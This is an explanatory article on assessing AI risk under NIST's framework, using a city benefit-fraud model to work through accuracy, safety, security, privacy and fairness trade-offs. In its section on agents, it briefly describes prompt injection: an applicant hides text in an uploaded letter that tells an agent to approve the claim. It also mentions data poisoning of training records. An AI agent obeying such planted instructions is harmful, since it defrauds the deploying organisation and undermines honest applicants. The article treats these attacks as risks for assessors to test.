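# AI risk assessment: weighing trustworthiness characteristics and the views of developers, deployers, users and affected people

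## What is a full AI risk assessment, and whose risks does it count?

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Companies, hospitals, banks and public agencies carry out these assessments before they use a system, and ideally again while it runs. A full assessment covers qualities such as accuracy, security, privacy and fairness, as well as how the risk looks to the people who build the system, run it, work with it or live with its results. Much of the current vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, which published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

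### The basic terms

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to people on low incomes and buys a model from a software company to help it find fraud. The model flags applications that resemble past frauds, and the city stops the payments on each flagged application while an investigator looks into it. Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 applications the city receives each year are fraudulent. The model flags 180 of those, along with 490 of the 9,800 honest ones.

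NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. In the benefits case, one such event is an honest applicant losing their payments. The probability is 5 per cent (490 out of 9,800), and the consequences range from a worrying letter to an eviction. The definition, which NIST took from the international standard ISO 31000, covers good consequences as well as bad ones, though risk management mostly concerns the bad.

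Harm is a bad consequence. According to NIST, it can affect individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. An applicant who cannot pay the rent suffers harm, as does the city if fraud goes undetected or a court orders it to pay compensation. A whole neighbourhood might also suffer harm if the model flags its residents more often than other people.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard NIST borrowed from, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. For the city, that means listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each problem is, and judging which risks it can accept. Assessment is one stage of risk management, which also includes first setting the scope and criteria, consulting people throughout, treating the risks and monitoring the results. If the city learns that the model often flags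 seasonal workers but does nothing about it, it has assessed the risk but not managed it.

An impact assessment begins with the people and groups whom the model may affect, and with their rights, and only then turns to the organisation and its system. It overlaps a good deal with risk assessment. NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes who does what in the life of an AI system, lists impact assessment among the tasks of AI risk management, covering issues from harmful bias to product safety and liability.

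Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its goals. Laws or industry rules may set the level, and where no guidelines exist, NIST expects organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST does not prescribe a level, but it says that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the risks can be managed.

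Suppose the city will accept wrongly stopping payments to at most 1 per cent of honest applicants. The model alone would do this to 5 per cent, so the city adds a safeguard by having a caseworker read every flagged file before any payment stops. If caseworkers catch four out of five mistaken flags, 98 honest people a year still lose their payments. Those 98 cases are the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, and at 1 per cent they just meet the city's limit. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure and the attempt draws resources away from the failures that matter most.

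But the city chose the limit, and the 98 applicants bear the remaining risk. NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on users and affected people, and it wants providers to document that risk to inform users. Its definition of tolerance, however, refers to the readiness of the organisation, or of someone else with a role in the system, to bear risk. A city can readily accept a risk that falls mostly on other people, which is a large part of why it matters whose views an assessment includes.

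### Why one test score is not enough

The company that sells this model could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95 per cent, since the model classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 applications correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate, and 490 of the 670 people the model flags (73 per cent) have done nothing wrong. A buyer could not learn either fact from the advertised accuracy alone.

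The score also leaves out the context of use, meaning the system's purpose, its setting and the population it is used on. Suppose two other cities buy the same model. In one, a flag only sends the file to a second reader, and a mistake delays the applicant by a day. The risk to honest applicants is far smaller there, although the model makes the same mistakes. The other city stops payments at once, as the original city did before it added its safeguard, but it has much less fraud, with 50 cases in 10,000. If the error rates stay the same, the model flags 45 fraudulent applications there and about 498 honest ones. More than nine in ten flags are now wrong, yet the accuracy is still 95 per cent. The error rates may well change too, if many people in that city have irregular incomes and few such people appeared in the company's test data.

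People's behaviour is part of the context too. NIST points out that people often take AI systems to be more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Caseworkers who think so might spot only one in five mistaken flags instead of four in five. The residual risk in the first city would then be 392 people a year, four times its limit. Testing the model in isolation could not reveal this increase, because the model itself would be unchanged.

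NIST gives further reasons to be careful with measurements. Laboratory results may differ from the risks in real use, and early results may differ from later ones, because systems and their surroundings change. The company may measure risk in a way that does not fit the city's purposes, or may not disclose how it measured. A metric can be too simple, people can game it, and it can miss differences between groups. The city may also lack a baseline to compare the model with. Caseworkers presumably suspected some honest applicants before the purchase too, but the city may have no record of how many, and NIST concedes that such human baselines are hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Being unable to measure a risk properly does not show whether it is high or low.

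### The NIST framework and its two demands

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed it through a public request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The framework is voluntary and written for organisations of every size and sector, for any use of AI. NIST is now revising it. US federal documents have mostly replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" (SI), keeping the same legal definition, since President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 at the end of September 2026, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

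The practical part of the framework consists of four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out in detail:

- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and runs through the other three functions.
- **Map** establishes the context: what the system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect, and how likely and how large each effect is.
- **Measure** covers testing and monitoring, with numbers or with qualitative methods, for the risks that came up in mapping.
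- **Manage** covers what the organisation does about the results.

NIST does not intend these functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, although it expects most organisations to put governance in place first and then start mapping. Risk assessment, in the sense above, happens mostly during the map and measure functions. By the end of mapping, an organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go decision". At that point the city should ask whether it needs a model at all, since a clearer application form might prevent more wrong payments than a fraud detector.

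The demand that an assessment cover several qualities at once comes from another chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST adds that addressing each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy, because there are usually trade-offs between them. It says an organisation should decide whether to deploy a system by considering all the relevant characteristics in context, alongside the costs and benefits.

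The demand to consider different parties' views comes from the same chapter. NIST writes that a developer "may have a different perception of the characteristics than the deployer", and that deciding whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a given purpose is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors". A broad set of interested parties should inform the decision.

This is a lot to ask, and NIST gives little guidance for cases where the answers conflict. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST says the choice depends on the values that matter in the context, and that the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST also gives no rule for a case in which the software company and the city find the model acceptable but the applicants do not.

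### The parties, and who counts as an "AI actor"

Four parties matter most. The developer, here the software company, builds the system or model. EU law calls a developer that places a system on the market under its own name a "provider". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the city. The user operates the system or reads its output, like the caseworker with the flagged files. The affected person is the applicant, who may never learn that the model exists.

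One party can hold two of these roles. A city that builds its own model is both developer and deployer, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is both user and affected person. When separate parties hold the roles, one may know little about what another does. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how others may use their systems. That seems especially likely with a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which people can use in many ways the developer did not choose.

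Other groups are involved besides these four. Suppliers provide data, components or whole models, and NIST cautions that their risk tolerance may not match their customer's. Procurement officers approve the purchase, while senior managers and the board are accountable for the outcome. Testers, auditors and impact assessors examine the system, and NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends keeping those who verify a model separate from those who build and use it. Regulators set and enforce legal limits, and standards bodies, researchers and advocacy groups contribute norms and criticism.

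"AI actors" share the decision whether to use AI at all. NIST took its definition of the term from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI actor as anyone with "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", such as a company that deploys AI or a person who operates it. AI actors are a subset of "stakeholders", the OECD's word for everyone involved in AI systems or affected by them, directly or indirectly. By these definitions, the benefit applicant is a stakeholder but not an AI actor. An early NIST concept paper followed the same usage and listed affected communities among the "stakeholders".

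The finished framework is less clear about who counts as an AI actor. Its executive summary quotes the OECD definition, which requires an active role, but in the appendix NIST lists end users, affected individuals and communities, and the general public under "Additional AI actors". It adds that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system, which is hard to reconcile with an active role. The entry on the public is odder. It says the public may provide "the motivation for actions taken by the AI actors", which seems to place the public outside the group.

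NIST comes closest to a reconciliation in its chapter on the framework's audience. The primary audience is the people who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of AI systems. Potentially affected people are also AI actors in this chapter, but they belong to a separate audience that "informs the primary audience", for instance by explaining likely effects or proposing limits on what the system may do. Users are hard to place because the primary audience includes people who manage the use of AI and the second audience includes end users.

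If only those with an active role are AI actors, the company and the city decide between them whether to use a model for benefit claims. If the appendix is the better guide, applicants share in that decision, but they also share responsibility for it, which seems unfair to people who may not know that the model exists. The most plausible reading is probably that affected people inform a decision that others make, and the framework's detailed provisions support this. Under the measure function, NIST has organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A city with a high tolerance for risk could therefore justify consulting less with the people who bear it. NIST's definition of harm always includes harm to applicants, but their say in the assessment depends largely on the organisation that conducts it.

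Responsibilities among the other parties also remain unsettled. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on handling AI incidents, such as attacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunction or misuse. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users" as an area for future work, a grouping that does not include affected people.

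## What does each trustworthiness characteristic ask an assessor to check?

In NIST's diagram of the seven characteristics, validity and reliability form the base, because a system that doesn't do its job isn't worth trusting, however private or secure it is. Accountability and transparency run alongside the others because they relate to all of them. An assessor who can't find out how a company trained its fraud model, for instance, will struggle to check the model's privacy or fairness. NIST also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a very secure model that treats applicants unfairly is still a bad model. But the seven characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, so an assessor first has to decide which ones matter. For example, a model that predicts river levels from rain gauges carries hardly any privacy risk.

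NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) contains a check for each characteristic under its measure function, and some checks are much stricter than others. An organisation has to demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, and it has to explain the model. For security, transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, it only has to examine the risks and document what it finds. A city could therefore complete the fairness check by examining its model and documenting that it is unfair. The manage function covers whether the city then addresses the problem.

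### Valid and reliable

NIST takes its definitions of validation and reliability from international standards. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An assessor of the benefits model checks whether it finds fraud among this city's applicants and whether it will still do so next year.

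The usual starting point is a table of counts. This one uses the city's 10,000 applications:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Honest | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Three measures come from it:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of honest applications that the model flags: 490 / 9,800 = 5 per cent.
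- The **false negative rate** is the share of fraudulent applications that the model misses: 20 / 200 = 10 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 180 / 670 = 27 per cent.

An honest applicant will care most about the false positive rate, the city treasurer perhaps about the false negative rate, and the caseworker about precision, because the caseworker needs to know how much to trust a flag. The three figures also differ in how certain they are. The false negative rate is estimated from only 200 frauds, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 15 per cent. The false positive rate is estimated from 9,800 honest applications, so the true rate is probably within half a percentage point of 5 per cent.

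NIST wants organisations to measure accuracy on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and to consider how people and the system perform together. It also suggests breaking down the results by data segment. To test reliability, the city can recalculate the error rates every month and look for drift, for instance at harvest time, when many applicants' incomes change.

A model can do well on all of this and still be invalid, because the table depends on knowing which applications are fraudulent, and that knowledge usually comes from past investigations. If investigators spent years looking mainly at one housing estate, most of the fraud elsewhere was recorded as honest. A model trained and tested on those records can score well by learning where investigators used to look. Investigators can check for this by examining a random sample of files that the model did not flag. If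 the table is right, 1,000 such files should contain about two frauds. If they find ten, the model is missing far more fraud than its score suggests.

### Safe

A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST also takes this definition from an international standard. Whether a system counts as safe depends heavily on who defines the conditions. If the software company defines them as normal operation with complete data, the definition does not cover a week in which half the income records fail to load.

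An assessor checking safety asks what the worst plausible outcome is, how often it might happen, and whether staff could stop it in time. NIST expects the residual risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance and the system to fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. NIST also expects safety metrics to cover response times as well as reliability.

Serious harm is rare in most tests, so counting it can mislead. Suppose the city follows 300 people whose payments it wrongly stopped, and none of them loses their home. By a statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit of the true rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of people followed, which here is 1 per cent. The city wrongly stops 98 payments a year, so these errors could still lead to about one eviction a year.

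The assessor checks response times with a drill, feeding the system faulty data and timing how long staff take to notice the problem, switch the model off and put things right. If the timing stops once the model is off, the city may record an excellent time of 20 minutes, even though caseworkers need three weeks to restart the payments by hand.

### Secure and resilient

A secure system keeps its data confidential, its workings intact and its service available by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient one withstands unexpected events, or at least gets worse gradually and safely. NIST names three common concerns, which in the city's case might look like this:

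- **Adversarial examples** are inputs that somebody designs to mislead a model. A fraudster might split one large payment into several small ones to avoid a flag.
- **Data poisoning** means corrupting the data a model learns from, for example by planting false records of honest claims.
- **Exfiltration** is the theft of the model or its data. A fraudster with a copy of the model could practise on it until a false claim gets through.

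For security, the assessor can measure the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. For resilience, the assessor can look mainly at how much of the service survives a disruption and how quickly the rest returns. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard against its risks, and proposes an agenda for making that use more resilient.

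A low attack success rate can understate the risk, because real attackers try repeatedly. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1 per cent, someone who submits 100 variants of a false claim has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the claims use stolen identities, the victims may lose their own benefits while the city investigates.

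### Accountable and transparent

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It gives no comparable definition of accountability in its chapter on the characteristics, and notes only that accountability presupposes transparency. An assessor can check whether, after a mistake, the applicant can find out that a model was involved, who answers for the decision, and how to get it corrected.

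No standard formula exists for this, but an assessor can trace a sample of past decisions. She draws 50 at random and tries to recover the model version, the data it used, its output and the name of the caseworker who confirmed each decision. If she succeeds for 40, one decision in five cannot be reconstructed. She can then look at appeals. NIST expects organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include the results in their evaluation metrics.

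Appeal figures can be ambiguous, though. Suppose the city mentions the model in every letter, in a paragraph of legal English on the second page, and receives nine appeals a year. Applicants may be content, or hardly any of them may have understood the paragraph. An assessor could phone a few dozen recipients to find out which is more likely.

The software company may also object to disclosure. NIST accepts that anyone designing transparency measures should consider their cost and the need to protect proprietary information. But it also points out that an opaque system is hard to assess for accuracy, security, privacy or fairness. If the company refuses to disclose, the assessor should probably also record as unverified any other characteristic that depends on the missing information.

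### Explainable and interpretable

NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which people often merge. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means, given the system's purpose. Transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how, and interpretability covers why. For one applicant, the model flagged her file on 3 March (*what*). It did so by giving weight to changes of address (*how*), because three moves in a year resemble past cases in which people claimed for flats they had already left (*why*).

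The assessor needs to know whether such an explanation is true and whether it helps anybody. To test whether it is true, the assessor can take 100 flagged files whose explanation names changes of address, remove those changes and run the model again. If 85 of the flags disappear, the stated reason mattered in 85 cases. The test is imperfect because the edited files may be unlike anything in the training data, but it catches explanations that have little to do with how the model works.

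The assessor has to test usefulness with people, by giving one group of caseworkers the flags alone and another group the flags with explanations, then counting how many mistaken flags each group catches. The second group could well do worse, because a fluent and accurate explanation of why a file looks suspicious may persuade a busy caseworker that it is fraudulent. Honest applicants would then lose their payments.

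### Privacy-enhanced

NIST defines privacy as the norms and practices that safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity, such as those that protect people from intrusion and let them control what others learn about them. An assessor asks which personal data the system takes in, what it could reveal to outsiders, and what it can infer about people.

The best-known formal measure of what a system reveals is differential privacy. Take two versions of the training data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A training procedure M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

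Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, including your record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without you. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an outsider learns very little about whether you were in the data. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee means almost nothing. A buyer therefore can't judge a company's claim of differential privacy without knowing its ε.

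Where no such guarantee exists, the assessor can attack the model. In a membership inference test, she tries to tell from the model's behaviour which records the company trained it on. If she flags 60 per cent of the training records as training data, but also 50 per cent of the records that weren't used in training, her advantage over guessing is 10 percentage points.

Both methods protect the people in the training data, but not a new applicant about whom the model infers something private. For example, it might in effect work out from a fall in household income and a move to a smaller flat that a couple has separated, before either of them has told anyone. NIST mentioned inferences of this kind as a new privacy risk in 2023, and its newer guidance gives them more attention. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, the source of the definition above, on 8 December. Pogorelec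 (2026) reported in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that the update is meant to help organisations manage privacy risks from AI and automated decisions.

### Fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST defines fairness cautiously, saying that it includes concerns for equality and equity and that perceptions of it differ between cultures and applications. It is more definite about bias, which it divides into three categories, none of which requires prejudice or intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, such as a history of investigating one estate more than others. Computational and statistical bias often results from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive bias arises from how people read and use the output, as when a caseworker trusts the computer too much.

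The assessor asks who bears the errors, most simply by calculating the error rates separately for each group. Suppose 1,960 of the city's 9,800 honest applicants are seasonal workers, and the model flags 294 of them, or 15 per cent. It flags 196 of the other 7,840, or 2.5 per cent. The overall false positive rate is still 5 per cent, but honest seasonal workers are six times as likely to be flagged as other honest applicants.

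The same model passes under a different measure. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, an outcome is suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Among the honest applicants, 85 per cent of seasonal workers and 97.5 per cent of the others avoid a flag, a ratio of 0.87, which is above the 0.8 limit. Both calculations are correct, so an assessor should choose the measure before seeing the results and be ready to defend the choice.

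Equal error rates wouldn't show that the system is fair, either. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. If the city accepts applications only through a website that doesn't work with screen readers, many blind residents won't be able to apply and so won't appear in the table.

### Language models and agents

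Most of these measures assume that each case has a right answer. Suppose the city now adds an assistant, built on a large language model, to answer applicants' questions, and later makes it an agent by letting it update their claims without a caseworker. The assistant's answers can be correct but misleading, and it can answer a question correctly once but get it wrong when an applicant phrases it differently.

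Validity testing for language models relies heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model's training data may include a public benchmark, in which case a high score partly reflects memorisation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Exclusive data should reduce the memorisation problem, but the city would still have to test the assistant on the city's own benefit rules.

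Assessors should check reliability separately for agents, because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps without error with probability p^k. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would finish a ten-step claim correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Assessors should run each whole task several times and report both the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent completes correctly on every run.

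Agents also add security risks. An applicant could upload a letter containing hidden text that instructs the agent to approve the claim, and the agent might follow the instruction. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft NIST report (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A shared classification helps an assessor see which kinds of attack she hasn't tried, but it doesn't define what counts as passing.

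One safety question is how much a model adds to what people can already do, which researchers call uplift. The basic method is to give the same task to two randomly chosen groups, one with the model and one without. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 12 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The task can be a dangerous one, such as breaking into a computer network, or a useful one, such as spotting mistaken fraud flags. Testing practice is still developing. NIST requested public comment on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) only in late November. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework to the public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outside assessors could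 not compare their methods with it.

Explainability is probably the weakest area. The White House acknowledged in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). A language model will readily give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced it, and there is no accepted score for how closely they match.

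Other characteristics also lack accepted measures. Fairness in open-ended conversation is hard to reduce to an error rate, although an assessor can send the assistant identical questions under different names and compare the replies. If an agent built on one company's model and another company's software makes a mistake while acting for a city, an assessor checking accountability can trace the records but has no agreed way to score the result. NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and it sensibly advises organisations to document any characteristic they will not or cannot measure. An honest report on the city's assistant might therefore contain several entries marked "not measured", which readers should not mistake for passes.

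### Other lists, and what NIST left out

The EU AI Act addresses many of the same characteristics in its requirements for high-risk systems, a category defined by use. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Privacy has no separate heading, largely because the EU already has a general data protection law. Fairness has none either, although providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights. Most of the EU requirements are things a provider must do or build in, whereas NIST lists qualities a system should have.

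The OECD's principles, first adopted in 2019, are broader. One covers robustness, security and safety, another covers transparency and explainability, and a third covers accountability. Fairness and privacy come under respect for human rights and democratic values, and the remaining principle covers inclusive growth, well-being and sustainability. Under that last principle, an assessor can ask whether the system is worth having at all, which none of NIST's seven characteristics covers.

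Human control is the most obvious omission from the seven characteristics. The EU requires that people be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a framework for bank examiners that gives human control its own heading among 16 components, but has no separate heading for fairness (OCC, 2026). NIST treats oversight as a process for organisations to define, assess and document during mapping. That seems too little in the benefits case, because the residual risk depends heavily on how many mistaken flags the caseworkers catch. An assessor can measure this by slipping files with known mistakes into the queue and counting how many the caseworkers miss.

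NIST's seven headings also leave out effects on workers. Someone has to read 670 flagged files a year, and the city may start judging caseworkers by how quickly they clear them. The OECD's principles mention labour rights, but an assessor who followed NIST's headings might never ask about workers. Environmental effects aren't among the headings either, but NIST does include a check on the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models, alongside its checks for privacy and fairness.

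### The dispute over the framework's content

That environmental check may be dropped. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It justified this on free speech grounds and said that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas" (AGORA's copy). Part of this reflects a reasonable worry that a government agency that helps define misinformation could end up discouraging lawful speech. But in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter warned that deployers who rely on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against these risks.

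The effect on the seven characteristics depends on how NIST interprets the instruction. The chapter that defines them doesn't mention misinformation or climate change, and its closest reference to diversity, equity and inclusion is the phrase "equality and equity" under fairness. Elsewhere, NIST expects the people who map a system's context to reflect demographic diversity, and it lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility among those who help design systems. NIST could delete those two passages without changing any of the checks. A broader revision might also remove the wording on equity and the environmental check. Even then, an assessor could compare error rates between groups, and anti-discrimination law may require a city to take the result into account. The White House's instruction did not mention NIST's separate July 2024 profile on generative AI, which discusses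 misinformation more.

NIST has not yet published the revision. It acknowledges the White House's instruction on its website and describes a revised version as "in progress". At the end of August 2026, NIST still planned to update the Playbook, its collection of suggested actions, after revising the framework.

Reports of a published "2.0" are unreliable. For example, CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a post on a vendor's blog, says that NIST issued a draft 2.0 with a profile for agents on 8 April 2026. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page instead lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, released on 7 April. Under the numbering rules in the 2023 document, only a major revision would become 2.0, and a minor one would be 1.1. NIST also committed to a formal review, with outside input, by 2028. The change of name from AI to SI is not a revision either because,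 as Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains, the executive order does not require agencies to rewrite existing documents. For now, an assessor using the NIST framework is using version 1.0.

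## When do the characteristics conflict?

Suppose the city asks the software company to make its model flag fewer honest seasonal workers, and the company replies that a fairer model would be less accurate. This trade-off may be mathematically unavoidable, so that no other supplier could do better. It may be a limit of present methods, which more data or a better technique could ease. Or the company may be repeating a claim it has never tested. The city needs to know which, because it would waste money trying to get around a mathematical limit, and it would harm applicants needlessly if it accepted a trade-off that nobody had measured.

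### Fairness measures that cannot all be equal

The best-known dispute about fairness in AI turned out to be about arithmetic. It concerned COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, which a judge may see when deciding on bail. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrest records for the next two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". These figures come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

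| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| Precision of a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. ProPublica called this bias. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and that the gap in errors was "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ.

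ProPublica replied that Northpointe was judging the scores as its customers would, and that defendants had reason to judge them differently. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. The reply also misstated its main figure, saying that COMPAS had misclassified 45 per cent of "higher risk" Black defendants. That figure is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who had a higher-risk score (805 of 1,795). Of the Black defendants with a higher-risk score, 37 per cent had no new arrest (805 of 2,174). The dispute was about the difference between these two rates, which are easy to confuse.

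Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ, equal precision rules out equal error rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. If a model misses a share FNR of the Np people it should flag, it correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR). If its precision is PPV (short for positive predictive value), each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. At a precision of 0.6, for example, there are two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) people whom the model should not flag gives the false positive rate:

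FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups. The last two factors multiply to 0.467 in both. The first group has a base rate of 0.5, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is about 47 per cent. The second has a base rate of 0.2, so p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the false positive rate is about 12 per cent. The model flags innocent people four times as often in the first group as in the second, although its flags are equally reliable in both.

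The developer could cut the false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate from 47 per cent to 12 per cent and keep the same precision, but the model would then miss 82.5 per cent of the guilty people in that group, instead of 30 per cent. With a better model, the developer could have false positive rates of 12 per cent and false negative rates of 30 per cent in both groups. Precision in the group with the higher base rate would then be 86 per cent, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in that group than in the other.

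Moving the cut-off doesn't close the gap in error rates either. Chouldechova found that the gap in COMPAS persisted at a cut-off of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, in which no shared cut-off closes the gap. Separate cut-offs for each group can equalise error rates, but by the formula, precision must then differ.

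The formula also shows that base rates can account for much of the COMPAS gap. The factor p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants only partly offset this.

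Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups**: of the people in either group who score 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class**: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
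- **Balance for the positive class**: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, where x is the average score of people who do not reoffend and y is the average score of those who do. This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so the same limit would apply if the city scrapped the model and had caseworkers estimate the risk of fraud.

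Hiding group membership from the model does not avoid the conflict either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

These results mostly concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. But a city might accept differences between groups of up to 5 percentage points on each measure, and it would need to know how often that is possible.

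Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, searched a grid of possible error rates and precisions for two groups and counted the combinations where the differences between the groups stayed within a given tolerance. The count rose from 3,640 with exact equality to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points.

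They also derived a formula for a simpler case that uses accuracy instead of precision. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, where d is at least 2γ, the share of all pairs of error rates that can meet the limits is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a tolerance of 0.05, that share is 75 per cent when the base rates differ by 0.2 and 36 per cent when they differ by 0.5.

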